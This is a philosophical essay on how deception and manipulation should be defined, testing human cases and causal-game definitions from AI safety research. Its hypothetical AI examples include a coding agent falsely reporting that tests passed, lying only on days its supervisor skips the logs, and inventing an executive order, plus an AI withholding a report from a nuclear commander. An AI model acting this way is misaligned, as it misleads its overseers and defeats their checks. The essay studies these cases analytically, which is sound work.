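A confident tone is usually closer to the suitcase example. People tend to hedge when they are unsure, so a flat answer suggests good grounds. If the assistant guesses in a confident tone that the vacuum will fit a certain cupboard, it can give the customer a false belief about its grounds even if the guess is right. Carson discusses a similar case, which Mahon takes up in his review of Carson's book *Lying and Deception* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A speaker sincerely asserts something but keeps quiet about serious reasons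 for doubt, intending the audience to think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. Carson calls this deception by withholding information. Mahon agrees that the speaker is attempting to deceive, but says the deception is about the strength of the evidence and shouldn't be described as withholding.

An assistant that sounds equally sure of everything complicates this, because its tone doesn't indicate which claims are reliable. Customers who know this can ignore the tone, but those used to human speakers may still rely on it.

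Suppose the assistant has its reply ready at once but shows three moving dots for four seconds before sending it. The dots conventionally mean that someone is writing, so they seem to express a false proposition in Cohen's extended sense. A blank pause is a less clear case, because the customer might attribute it to a slow connection. But if the assistant normally takes longer on harder questions, a pause is some evidence that it is working on the answer, and faking one is like packing the suitcase.

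The classification matters more if manipulation is less serious than deception, as Cohen thinks it normally is. Fallis argues that cases like Pill are even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. If Cohen were right, much of what happens on the internet would be morally better than old-fashioned deception, and Fallis finds that hard to believe.

### Pill as a causal game

We need to assume some prices before we can classify Pill under the causal-game definition. Suppose a pack of the blue pills costs $12, a pack of the rival's orange pills costs $10, and a stronger pill would be worth $5 more to the buyer. She would choose blue if she knew it was stronger and orange if she knew the two were equally strong. She sees the blue pills and buys them.

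By the acceptance test, she believes that the blue pills are stronger, which is false. The company intends her purchase, because white pills would have been just as good for it if the sale had been guaranteed. It would have chosen blue however strong the pills were, so by the same test it doesn't believe that they are stronger. All three conditions that Sahbane and colleagues list are met, and the verdict is deception. (If the packs had cost the same, she would have had no reason to switch on learning the truth, and the test might have found no belief.)

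The repairs to the definition don't change this conclusion. The blue colour changed what the buyer thought, compared with white. If the company chose blue because it makes pills seem strong, it also intended the false belief as a means to the sale. Cohen's distinction concerns whether anything the buyer received expressed a falsehood, and the definition doesn't depend on that.

The 2022 definition from Ward and colleagues implies the opposite. It is based only on equilibria. The company would make its pills blue whatever their strength, so the colour carries no information and a buyer who responds optimally ignores it. The company then gains nothing by choosing one colour over another, so it has no incentive to influence her, and therefore none to deceive her. This agrees with Cohen, but only because the model leaves out the bias that makes buyers respond to the colour.

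A modeller could use the same idea on purpose, by replacing the buyer with a careful reasoner who sees the same things and knows how companies choose colours. A false belief would count as produced by deception only if the careful reasoner would share it. This test would exclude Pill and keep the suitcase, at least if few people pack for show. But it would also exclude clumsy lies. If the company printed "twice as strong" on every box whatever was inside, a careful reasoner who knew this would ignore the claim, so the company would not count as deceiving the people who believed it.

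### Keeping someone in the dark

When someone stays silent, the target may have no cue to respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scheme by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan that distinguishes acting from allowing something to happen, and having a false belief from lacking a true one. The examples in the table are adapted from the same entry.

| | The target has a false belief | The target lacks a true belief |
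|---|---|---|
| The sender acts | Telling someone that a resignation was for health reasons, knowing it was for mismanagement | Hiding the newspaper page that reports a distant earthquake |
| The sender lets it happen | Leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected | Not mentioning the earthquake |

Chisholm and Feehan count all four as deception. Mahon says the cases in the right-hand column may only keep someone ignorant. A person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while a person who thinks it is Riga is mistaken, and on this view a deceiver must cause or sustain a mistake. This leaves open whether letting a mistake continue is enough to count as deception.

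The two columns are hard to distinguish in practice because people fill gaps with assumptions. If nobody mentions the vacuum cleaner's battery, one customer may never think about it, while another assumes that it lasts as long as most batteries do. The assistant's silence is the same in both cases. The acceptance test doesn't help, because under it a customer who buys while thinking "it's probably fine" can also count as having a false belief.

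### Carson's condition

Carson's condition for deceptive silence is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide the information. His example is a tax adviser who knows of a legitimate exemption that would save a client a lot of money but doesn't mention it. In the passage that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, he says that she thereby intentionally causes the client to believe falsely that there is no way to save more. Cohen applies the same condition to hidden motives and concludes that hiding them usually isn't deception.

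The condition is plausible partly because an expectation can turn silence into evidence. Suppose the client starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that some further exemption applies. If a neighbour who knows nothing about tax doesn't mention one, the chance stays at 30%. But if the client thinks the adviser would mention an available exemption nine times out of ten, the adviser's silence lowers it to

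(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

The client's confidence that nothing more can be saved has risen from 70% to 96%. The adviser's silence gave the client a reason to hold this false belief, whereas the neighbour only left the client ignorant.

This calculation uses what the client *predicts* the adviser will do, which can differ from what the client is *entitled* to. A client who knows the adviser is unreliable is still owed the information, but won't infer anything from the adviser's silence. A trusting shopper at a flea market may expect sellers to point out every fault, though nobody has promised that. Carson's list includes both kinds of case, since a "clear expectation" can be a prediction, while a promise or an obligation creates an entitlement.

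Mahon objects in the review that an adviser doesn't intend to deceive just because she is expected to disclose something. She deceives if she intentionally causes the false belief, but she might break her professional duty without intending that. The test for intention that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2024 can separate such cases. Suppose one adviser keeps quiet about the exemption to avoid extra paperwork. If she told the client, she would have to offer to do the paperwork, so telling them would be no more attractive even if they were certain never to claim the exemption. She therefore doesn't intend the client's mistake. Another adviser keeps quiet because she earns a commission on a savings plan that the client wouldn't need if they claimed the exemption. If the client were certain to buy the plan anyway, telling them would be just as good for her as keeping quiet. She therefore intends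 the purchase, and she also intends the false belief if she sees it as the way to get the purchase.

### Withholding an unread report

The 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues goes much further than Carson. In one of its examples, an AI system and a human commander work in a nuclear command system. An intelligence report indicates whether another country is about to attack. The AI system hasn't read the report but decides whether to give it to the commander, who then decides whether to launch. The AI system gets 1 if the commander doesn't launch and −1 if the commander does. The commander gets 1 for launching when the report indicates an attack or holding back when it doesn't, and −1 otherwise.

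Let p be the probability that the report predicts an attack. If the system passes the report on, the commander launches with probability p, and the system earns 1 − 2p on average. If it denies the report, the commander has to act on p alone.

| | System's payoff if it reveals | System's payoff if it denies | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0.6 | 1, because the commander never launches | Denies |
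| p = 0.8 | −0.6 | −1, because the commander always launches | Reveals |

When p is 0.2, the commander never launches, but would launch one time in five if the system revealed the report, so the system has an incentive to influence the commander. That influence would disappear if the commander could read the report anyway, so the system also has an incentive to signal the report's contents. It therefore has an incentive to deceive the commander about those contents, even though it doesn't know them itself. When p is 0.8, it has no such incentive, although its goal is the same and it still hasn't read the report.

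Under the three-condition definition, the system also deceives at p = 0.2 whenever the report predicts an attack. The system intends the commander to hold back, and the commander acts as if no attack were coming. The system's choice doesn't depend on the report, so by the acceptance test it doesn't believe that no attack is coming.

But the commander knows that the system has withheld the report, and is rightly 80% confident that the report predicts no attack. Mahon would presumably call this keeping someone in the dark. The commander is worse off, averaging 0.6 instead of the 1 that reading the report would bring. Ward and colleagues defend a broad definition for safety-critical systems, arguing that it gives more assurance. They also say that a definition based on honesty, which requires a system to signal accurately what it has observed, would exclude this case. However, a system could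 then satisfy the definition by manipulating its own beliefs, for example by not reading reports that it has an incentive to withhold.

### Adding what the target is owed

Whether the system deceives the commander seems to depend on whether it is supposed to give the commander the report, which the game doesn't specify. If its job is to deliver every report, the commander can complain about more than not knowing what this one says. If the report is meant for another office and the commander has no right to see it, withholding it is ordinary secrecy. Both versions have the same graph, probabilities and payoffs, so neither causal definition distinguishes them.

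Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception covers withheld signals. It could take expectations into account, because whether a signal counts as deceptive depends on what it means. Silence about a battery means "no known fault" only if the customer could expect the assistant to mention a fault. But the definition doesn't say how to decide what she could expect. Kenton and colleagues include silence because they think AI systems should cooperate with people, which comes close to assuming that people are always owed relevant information.

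A causal model could include a variable for the information the sender owes the target. The modeller would then compare the sender's behaviour with a reference policy that discloses only what is owed, and count silence as deception only if this policy would have prevented the false belief. In the first version of the report game, the reference policy reveals the report, so withholding it changes what the commander accepts. In the second version, the reference policy also withholds the report, so the system leaves the commander uninformed but does not deceive them. The intention condition would still be necessary to exclude advisers who fail to disclose what they owe merely out of laziness.

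This would still count the commander's 80% confidence as a belief. It also wouldn't represent a betrayed expectation. At an equilibrium, the target responds to the sender's actual policy, so a client would already know that the adviser hides exemptions and would learn nothing from her silence. The model can include a client who wrongly trusts her only if players can be mistaken about one another's policies.

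The same variable could help with cues. If regulators required drug companies to reserve blue for double-strength pills, buyers would be entitled to rely on the colour, and a company that sold a single-strength pill in blue would be expressing a falsehood even by Cohen's standard.

It is hard to decide who sets how much disclosure customers are owed. A shop could state in its terms of service that its assistant doesn't mention faults unless asked. If that reduced what customers were owed, the assistant's silence about the battery could stop counting as deception, even if most customers never read the terms and still believed the battery would last. An evaluator would need a standard for disclosure that the shop couldn't lower by publishing a disclaimer.

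## Lies that the hearer weighs with sound reasoning

When a speaker tells an outright lie, it hardly matters how much they were obliged to disclose, because people who ask a question can usually expect an answer that the speaker believes. A lie normally deceives anyone who believes it, but it is less clear whether it also manipulates someone who had good reason to believe it.

### A false test report

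In an invented example, a coding agent writes software for a company, and a human supervisor decides whether to merge each piece of code into the company's product. Before she hears from the agent, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the code works. She knows from long records that the agent reports "tests passed" for 95% of working code. It also does so for 10% of broken code, either because the tests missed the fault or because the agent lied. This time the tests failed, and the agent reports "tests passed" anyway. The supervisor's probability that the code works becomes

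(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 0.57 / 0.61 ≈ 0.93

Merging working code gains the company 1 and merging broken code loses it 5, so she should merge only if the code is more than 83% likely to work. The report leads her to merge code she would otherwise have held back, and the product breaks.

She made no mistake in her reasoning. She correctly allowed for about 7 in every 100 "tests passed" reports to come with broken code. Relying on the reports still gains the company an average of 0.57 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.37 per piece of code, compared with 0 from merging nothing.

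The hearer's reasoning doesn't need a false premise. She starts from a true one, that the agent *reported* that the tests passed, and works out how likely the code is to work. This fits the claim in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* that deceiving an uncertain person doesn't require a false premise.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, distinguishes accounts that define manipulation by the process of influence from those that define it by the outcome. Accounts on which manipulation bypasses or subverts reason are mostly of the first kind, and Noggle's is of the second. Here the process was sound but the outcome was a false belief, so the agent manipulated the supervisor on an outcome account but not on a process account.

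### The argument that all deception is manipulation

Noggle holds that manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of the ideals for such states. If he is right, all deception is manipulation, because it tries to make people's beliefs fall short of the ideals for beliefs. Cohen calls Noggle's reasoning compelling and says he knows of no one who has tried to refute it directly.

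The argument depends on what the ideal for a belief is. Noggle's ideal is truth, and by that standard the report made the supervisor's belief worse, because it raised her confidence in a falsehood from 60% to 93%. One could instead hold that a belief should fit the evidence, in which case hers is faultless and staying at 60% would have been a mistake.

Noggle has a good reason to choose truth. His definition concerns what the manipulator is trying to do to the other person. A liar is trying to cause an error, and succeeds whether or not the hearer could have avoided it. Claudia Mills reaches a similar result by defining manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. The supervisor responded sensibly to the agent's report, but the agent had no passing tests to back it up.

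Krstić and Saville also conclude that all deception is manipulation, but they focus on covertness. In a passage that Cohen quotes, they say that "purposeful covert manipulations constitute deception" and that manipulations which aren't covert are simply manipulations. The supervisor's sound reasoning doesn't count against their view, because they think a manipulator can use someone's reasoning without interfering with it. Taken literally, though, their formula would make a subliminal advertisement deceptive even if it gave the viewer no false belief, so it probably needs a further condition.

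An example by Moti Gorin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that manipulation can work through sound reasoning. James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to live if God did not exist, and James knows this. James gives him rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques is convinced and kills himself, as James had hoped. James needed Jacques to reason well, yet it is natural to say that James manipulated him.

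If that is right, the agent may have manipulated the supervisor even though she reasoned well. But it doesn't follow that every liar manipulates, because James built a plan around what he knew about Jacques, and many liars have no such plan.

Distinguishing deception from manipulation also matters in practice, because it can affect who is responsible. Cohen cites Todd Long's view that people remain morally responsible for what they do when someone has only given them false information, but not when someone has gained control of their psychological mechanisms. The supervisor plausibly fits the first case. She isn't to blame for the lie, but she decided to merge code based on reports she knew were sometimes false, and she can reasonably be asked to defend that decision.

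### Grumpy

Cohen offers several counterexamples to the claim that all deception is manipulation. In one, which he calls Grumpy, a man named Smith is in a bad mood and doesn't want to talk to anyone. A passer-by asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but giving it might lead to another question, so he snaps "No clue!" His lie gives the passer-by a false belief about what Smith knows, but Cohen says it isn't manipulation.

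Cohen starts from the common description of manipulators as people who pull strings or push buttons. A manipulator pays attention to the target, has some idea of how the target's mind works, and gives the target a part to play in a plan. Smith does none of this. The plain meaning of his words is enough to mislead the passer-by, and he wants nothing from the man except to be left alone. Cohen compares a crude lie to turning someone's head away so that they can't see, and suggests that it can be closer to coercion than to manipulation. In his 2025 chapter, he adds that the passer-by's capacity to deliberate worked adequately, given the false information he had.

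One objection is that Smith does use some psychological insight. He predicts that a helpful answer will lead to another question, so he chooses an answer that will prevent it. This takes little insight, but some manipulation takes hardly any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a teenager's nagging for a new phone as manipulation, and nagging requires little understanding of parents beyond knowing that they get tired of it.

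Cohen could reply that the teenager is at least engaging with the parent, whereas Smith is trying to avoid engaging with anyone. He says that getting rid of someone can be the *goal* of manipulation, but that the *process* has to engage the person. He also admits that his comparison can't settle the matter without a fuller theory of manipulation.

Another objection is that "manipulate" may sound wrong here only because "lie" is more informative. It would be odd to say only that a murderer harmed the victim, but it would be true. If the same applies to Grumpy, our reluctance to say that Smith manipulated the passer-by is weak evidence that he didn't.

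Whether the coding agent counts as a manipulator by Cohen's criteria depends on how it came to lie. If it reports "tests passed" whenever it runs out of time, it takes no more account of the supervisor than Smith does of the passer-by. If instead it has learned that she reads the test logs on Mondays, and it makes false reports only on other days, it is adapting to her habits, and its lies look much more like manipulation.

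Training makes this harder to decide. A developer might have trained the agent on thousands of supervisors' decisions, and that training might have reinforced the words "tests passed" because they got code merged. The agent might now use them without representing anything about the supervisor it is talking to. It is unclear whether the attention to the target that Cohen looks for has to occur during the conversation, or whether it is enough that training selected the words for their effect on similar supervisors.

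Cohen also suggests that misleading someone without lying is usually a better example of manipulation than lying, because the speaker has to plan how the hearer will reach the wrong conclusion. For instance, the agent might run only the three easiest tests and report that every test it ran had passed. Clea Rees argues that misleading people in this way is worse than lying, because it betrays their trust in what speakers imply as well as in what they say. Cohen's explanation is that misleading people can wrong them by manipulating them as well as by deceiving them.

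This seems inconsistent with his 2018 paper, which treats a false implicature as false content. A supervisor who concludes that the agent ran a reasonable set of tests is interpreting it correctly. Her judgment works as well with the implicature as it does with an outright lie, so it is hard to see why only one of them would interfere with how it works.

### Liar

In another of Cohen's cases, Larry answers people's questions with beautiful false stories because he enjoys inventing them. The stories are believable, and he knows his listeners expect the truth, but he doesn't care how the stories affect them. Cohen says Larry deceives them, because he intentionally tells them falsehoods when they are entitled to expect the truth. But he doesn't manipulate them, because manipulation requires an intention to influence someone. Larry is the opposite of Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who cares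 about the effect of his words but not whether they are true.

But Larry isn't a deceiver under Carson's definition either, because he doesn't intend to cause false beliefs. Philosophers who think lying doesn't require an intention to be believed can say he lies without deceiving anyone.

In the same paper, Cohen says that Paul doesn't deceive Mary when he gives her false beliefs while trying to make her like him, because he doesn't intend those beliefs. Larry doesn't intend his listeners' false beliefs either, but he tells them things he knows are false. To count this as deception, Cohen needs a definition under which telling known falsehoods to people who expect the truth is enough. He acknowledges that this argument relies on a particular view of deception.

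Someone might reply that Larry must have some intention to be believed, since he tells his stories as if they were true. Cohen answers that almost everything we do refers to other people indirectly, so an intention this weak can't be enough for manipulation. But then it also seems too weak for deception under Carson's definition. If it is strong enough to make Larry a deceiver, he does intend to influence people, and Cohen loses his reason for saying that Larry doesn't manipulate them. The case therefore separates deception from manipulation only for someone who already rejects Carson's definition.

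A simpler argument is that if deception can be unintentional and manipulation can't, some deception isn't manipulation. Cohen attributes the view that deception can be unintentional to Jonathan Adler and others. The argument has less force for definitions written for AI systems, since Kenton and colleagues don't require intention for either deception or manipulation.

A coding agent could resemble Larry. Suppose most of the reports in its training data ended with "all tests passed", and it ends its reports that way without running any tests. It would write the line even in a file that nobody reads. The supervisor would have the same false belief as before, but the developers would have to fix the agent differently. Changing the reward for getting code merged might discourage an agent that lies to get merges, but it wouldn't correct a habit copied from other people's reports. If the untrue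 line doesn't benefit the agent, Kenton and colleagues would call it an error, not deception.

### A lie that nobody would dare to invent

Cohen's 2018 paper describes a more complicated lie. A tells B something false that sounds too implausible to believe. B then reasons that saying it would be unreasonably risky if it weren't true, and that A isn't that bold. So B believes it, as A planned.

Cohen says that A has manipulated B but not deceived him. In his view, a falsehood deceives only if it *directly* causes the false belief, meaning that the hearer takes the falsehood to justify the belief. He says that B didn't believe A's assertion and was misled by his own misjudgment of how bold A was.

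The coding agent can tell a lie like this too. Suppose it tells the supervisor that the head of the company has ordered the code to go out without review. She thinks there is only a 1% chance of such an order. But she could easily check, so she thinks that the agent would invent one only once in a thousand times. If there really were an order, it would report it 95% of the time. Her probability that the order is real becomes

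(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The supervisor makes the same calculation here as for the test report, with different numbers. The claim has a low prior probability, but false claims of this kind are rarer still. In both cases she infers that something is probably true because the agent said it. If the lie about the order is only an indirect cause of her belief, then so is the lie about the tests. A lie could then never deceive someone who considered how reliable the speaker was.

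Cohen could point out that B was wrong about A, but the supervisor was right about how often the agent gives false reports. If the agent actually invents an order one time in ten, the correct probability is about 9%, and she has badly misjudged it.

But an ordinary lie can exploit the same kind of misjudgment. Suppose the developer releases a new version of the agent that reports "tests passed" for 40% of broken code. The supervisor can't know this yet and assumes the rate is still 10%. She therefore still thinks that code with a "tests passed" report is 93% likely to work, when the correct figure is 78%, too low for her to merge it. She is now wrong about the agent, as B was wrong about A. It would be very strange to conclude that the agent's lies no longer deceive her because it lies more often than she thinks.

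B's mistake about A need not come from bad reasoning either. If A has always been cautious, B has good reason to think that A wouldn't take such a risk. A cautious person's willingness to make a risky claim is evidence that the claim is true. Here that evidence is misleading, so A presumably deceives B under an evidence-based definition like the one Fallis defends.

Cohen is probably right that A manipulates B, since A has to anticipate in some detail what B will think. But A can also be deceiving him.

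### How the definitions classify these lies

Suppose the coding agent earns a reward whenever the supervisor merges its code. Under the causal-game definition, its false test report is deception. The agent intends the merge, because an honest report would have been just as good for it if the merge had been guaranteed. The supervisor believes that the code works, because she acts as if she had observed that it did and would have refused it if she had observed that it didn't. The agent would have reported "tests passed" in this case whatever the test results, so by the acceptance test it doesn't believe that the code works.

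Smith also deceives the passer-by. He would have been happy to tell the truth if nobody was going to ask him anything else, so he intends the man to leave without another question. This verdict assumes that the passer-by would have asked again if he had realised that Smith knew the way. If the passer-by was too shy to ask again, he would have behaved the same whether or not he realised this, and by the acceptance test he would have no belief about what Smith knows.

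Larry doesn't deceive anyone under the causal-game definition. His listeners' decisions don't affect anything he wants, so he can't intend those decisions. The lie that nobody would dare to invent counts as deception if A tells it to get B to do something and B then does it, because the definition doesn't depend on B's reasons for believing A. Cohen reaches the opposite verdict in both cases because he considers what the speaker says and how directly it produces the belief. The causal-game definition is based on what the speaker is trying to get the hearer to do.

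Requiring the sender to intend the false belief as well wouldn't change either verdict, since Larry doesn't intend one and A does.

Most of these lies also count as manipulation under Kenton and colleagues' definition, if a false belief alone counts as a faulty mental state. The supervisor's merge benefits the agent, and the passer-by's departure benefits Smith. Larry's lies don't count, because his pleasure comes from inventing the stories and his listeners do nothing that benefits him. If only faulty reasoning counted, the test report and "No clue!" would no longer be manipulation, and the bold lie would be manipulation only if B had been careless in judging A.

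Carroll and colleagues' proposed definition gives similar results because successful lies are nearly always covert. No one would believe a sentence that the speaker had just announced was a lie. The supervisor knows that some reports are false, but she doesn't know that this is one of them. Larry's lies are covert too, but he doesn't behave as if he had an incentive to change what anyone thinks or does, so he probably isn't a manipulator under this definition.

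| | "Tests passed" | Grumpy | Liar | Bold lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-game definition of deception | Deception | Deception | No | Deception |
| Cohen on deception | Deception | Deception | Deception | No |
| Cohen on manipulation | Depends on how the agent came to lie | No | No | Manipulation |
| Kenton and colleagues on manipulation, if any false belief counts | Manipulation | Manipulation | No | Manipulation |
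| Carroll and colleagues on manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Probably not | Manipulation |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |

Tarsney's definitions are harder to apply to private facts. If the supervisor could have read the test logs and they count as public information, the false report is both deceptive and manipulative, because it moved her away from the belief and the choice she would have endorsed after reading them. But the passer-by couldn't learn what Smith knows from any amount of public information, so comparing the passer-by's belief with a better-informed one wouldn't show that "No clue!" had misled him.

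None of the lies is manipulation if manipulation has to bypass reason. Each hearer forms a belief by considering what the speaker said, and B thinks about it more than most people would. A modeller can check this for the supervisor by substituting a flawless reasoner, as with the buyer in Pill. Given the same records and costs, the flawless reasoner would also merge the broken code, so the lie didn't depend on a defect in the supervisor's reasoning.

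The same is true of the new version of the agent, as long as the flawless reasoner has only the old records. If the developer had warned the supervisor that the new version gave more false reports and she had ignored the warning, the flawless reasoner, given the same warning, would have held the code back, while she would have merged it. The lie would then have worked partly because she reasoned badly. But she would still have considered the report before merging the code, so the lie wouldn't count as manipulation if the only test is whether it bypassed her reasoning.

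## Influence that creates no false belief

Someone can have all the relevant facts right and still give in to influence that seems manipulative. If it is manipulative, then manipulation doesn't require a false belief, and an AI system that never deceives anyone could still manipulate people.

### Open influence

In Cohen's example, a daughter makes a minor decision about her own life, and her mother asks how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter knows that the decision is minor and none of her mother's business, and she sees that her mother is trying to make her feel guilty. She gives in anyway, because her mother's guilt trips tend to work on her.

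In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, one parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During their discussion, the first parent calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. The second parent sees what has happened, but correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. In another of Cohen's cases, Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her something he would rather keep to himself. This usually works, even though he knows exactly what she is doing.

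In a fourth case, Dan feels lazy and wants John to solve a maths problem for him, so he says it is a bit too difficult for him and that John will work it out in no time. John knows he is vain about his own ability, but he takes the problem anyway. This case is less useful because Dan has probably lied about the difficulty, and John may believe him even while seeing through the flattery. Cohen's 2025 chapter has a cleaner version, in which someone flatters a colleague at every opportunity to make her more helpful, but only praises things he really admires.

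Influence can also be hidden without creating a false belief. Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Skinner didn't know what his students were doing, but their influence didn't require him to believe anything false.

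Cohen gives the example of asking to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make some copies". Research has found that this works about as well as saying that you are in a rush, although it gives the other person no real reason to agree. The example is less clear under the acceptance test, which infers beliefs from behaviour. If the other person would have refused had she known there was no rush, she is acting as if she had learned that there was one. She therefore counts as having a false belief under the test, although she may not have thought about whether there was a rush at all.

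### Bělohrad's argument from hidden intentions

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception. Cohen reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. All manipulation involves a lack of transparency about the manipulator's true intentions.
2. That lack of transparency gives the target a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind, which makes it deception.
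3. So all manipulation is deception.

This would explain what is wrong with flattering a colleague sincerely. All the praise is true, but she wrongly thinks it is spontaneous. If the argument works, a good enough test for deception that covered beliefs about the manipulator's aims would also detect every case of manipulation.

The open cases are counterexamples to the first premise because the daughter, the reluctant parent and Samson all know what the other person is trying to do. Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but he says the important question is whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about her intentions and still succeed.

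Cohen replies that announcing a guilt trip is different from carrying one out. If a mother only says that she could make her daughter feel guilty, the daughter may feel nothing, but that doesn't show that a real guilt trip depends on concealment. This seems right, since a mother could say "I'm going to make you feel guilty about this, because it always works" and then succeed.

His other reply is that some manipulation works even when the manipulator explains it. In open-label placebo treatment, doctors tell patients that their pills are placebos, and Cohen cites growing evidence that the pills still help. This example is weaker, because the doctor is probably not manipulating anyone in the relevant sense. The patient has heard an honest explanation and decided to take the pill. Her body's response may not depend on her reasons, but the same is true when an orthopaedist sets a broken bone,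 and that isn't manipulating the patient in the relevant sense either.

### Why open manipulation isn't simply coercion

Bělohrad also argues that the open cases are really coercion, presumably because if someone sees what is happening and still can't resist, the influence has overpowered her. Carroll and colleagues similarly classify influence as coercion when the person is aware of it but doesn't assent.

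Cohen gives four reasons to reject this, using seduction as his example:

- **Responsibility.** Coercion usually excuses people. If open seduction were coercion, someone who had an affair could escape blame by showing that the other person had openly seduced them.
- **Consent.** Coerced sex is rape, so sex that resulted from open seduction would be rape too, which is absurd.
- **Mutual influence.** A wife seduces her husband to keep him at home. He realizes this and starts pretending that he needs to go out, and she sees through the pretence but keeps playing along. They are openly manipulating each other, but it would be strange to say that each is coercing the other.
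- **Mild influence.** Drug companies often send attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, but the pleasant attention still affects what they prescribe. Nobody has forced them to do anything.

He adds that people usually have more control over how they respond to an influence when they can see it. If an open guilt trip were coercive, a hidden one should be even more so.

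The same reasoning applies to guilt. If the daughter misses a friend's wedding because her mother made her feel guilty about going, the friend can reasonably blame the daughter. The friend would have much less reason to blame her if her mother had threatened her with violence.

Influence does not become coercion just because it is hard to resist. In Cohen's 2025 chapter, a gang member threatens to beat someone up unless they hand over their shoes, while a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers someone a million dollars for theirs. The offer may be much harder to refuse than the threat, but we normally regard only the threat as coercive and only consent to the offer as valid. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines coercion as offering people "irresistible incentives". Its example is an imminent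 threat of physical harm, but the problem is that the definition also fits the million-dollar offer.

Someone who agrees with Bělohrad could say instead that open guilt trips and seductions are neither manipulation nor coercion, but some other kind of pressure. That would keep his conclusion by narrowing the word "manipulation" to exclude some of the examples people give most readily.

### Stroke

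Cohen also rejects the second premise. Under Carson's condition for deceptive silence, a buyer who doesn't tell a seller why she wants a product hasn't deceived him. Cohen adds, on grounds of privacy, that if hiding an intention were deceptive by default, people would have at least some duty to reveal their inner lives to anyone they talked to.

Most hidden intentions have nothing to do with manipulation, so he considers a narrower version of the premise, that when hiding an intention is enough to make an act manipulative, it is also enough to make it deceptive. His counterexample is a case he calls Stroke. Isaac has recovered well from a stroke, but a minor disability makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one from her favourite shop when she remembers that Isaac used to be proud of his carpentry and has a soft spot for her. She goes to his door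 instead and tells him that she really needs a new shelf, and he immediately offers to make one. He thinks she came because she needed a shelf, but her aim was to help him.

Cohen says that Nicole manipulated Isaac by appealing to his vanity and his affection for her, but didn't deceive him. She did need a shelf, and neighbours don't normally have to explain their kind motives. He thinks requiring this would even be dangerous, because it would make it harder to help people without hurting their self-respect.

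The argument from privacy explains why Nicole needn't volunteer her motive, but she has done more than stay silent. Her request suggests that she came because she needed his help, although she was about to buy a shelf elsewhere. If that is a false implicature, she has deceived him by the standard in Cohen's own 2018 paper. Cohen could reply that asking for a favour doesn't imply that you have no other reason for asking. This is a close call, but even if the request was deceptive, Nicole wasn't necessarily wrong to make it, since the good that a small deception does could justify it.

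### Stroke as a causal game

To apply the causal-game definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, the modeller must first specify how Isaac would react to the truth. Suppose Nicole's motive is a chance variable. With probability 0.9 she simply needs help, and otherwise she wants to cheer Isaac up. She makes the same request in both cases. When she wants to cheer him up, she gains 3 if he makes a shelf and 1 if she buys one from her favourite shop.

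When she wants to cheer Isaac up, asking him earns her 3 and going to the shop earns her 1. If the modeller guaranteed that he would make a shelf anyway, going to the shop would earn her 4, so she intends him to make it. The acceptance test also implies, rather oddly, that she has no belief about her own motive, because she would ask him either way. The condition that she doesn't believe she simply needs help therefore holds.

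The remaining question is whether Isaac has a false belief about Nicole's motive. If he would help a neighbour who needed a shelf but refuse one who was trying to cheer him up, he accepts that Nicole simply needs help, which is false, so she deceives him. If he would make the shelf in either case, because he likes her or misses carpentry, then under the test he has no belief about her motive, and she doesn't deceive him. Also requiring Nicole to intend the false belief wouldn't change either result, as long as she knows how he would react, because she needs him to misunderstand her only if the truth would make him refuse.

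This supports a weaker version of Bělohrad's second premise, in which a hidden intention leads to deception only if knowing about it would have changed what the target did. This version still conflicts with Cohen's verdict if Isaac would have refused had he known. Adding a variable for what the target is owed, as with withheld information, would remove the conflict if neighbours don't owe each other an explanation of their motives.

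### Guilt without a false belief

The daughter accepts that her decision is important only if she would act differently on learning that it wasn't. But she already knows it isn't important, and she gives in anyway. She is also right about what her mother is doing. Under the acceptance test, she therefore has no false belief about her decision's importance or her mother's behavior, so her mother isn't a deceiver under the causal-game definition.

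This assumes that she isn't wrong about anything else that matters. Suppose she gives in because she thinks her mother will be miserable for weeks, but her mother will have forgotten about it by the evening. She then believes something false, and if she would have refused had she known the truth, the guilt trip may also be deception. Real guilt trips often contain claims like this, so checking that the target noticed the tactic isn't enough to rule out deception.

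The daughter's guilt doesn't seem to involve a false belief, because she would sincerely say that she is doing nothing wrong. Someone could also argue that feeling guilty includes judging that one is doing wrong, but it seems more accurate to say, as Noggle's account would, that her emotion doesn't fit her beliefs.

Kenton and colleagues list guilt-tripping among the manipulative tactics a language agent might use. If an agent made the daughter feel guilty and benefited from her compliance, the influence would be manipulation under their definition, because either her guilt was excessive or she faced the agent's displeasure if she refused. It would not be manipulation under Carroll and colleagues' proposed definition, because the influence is not covert.

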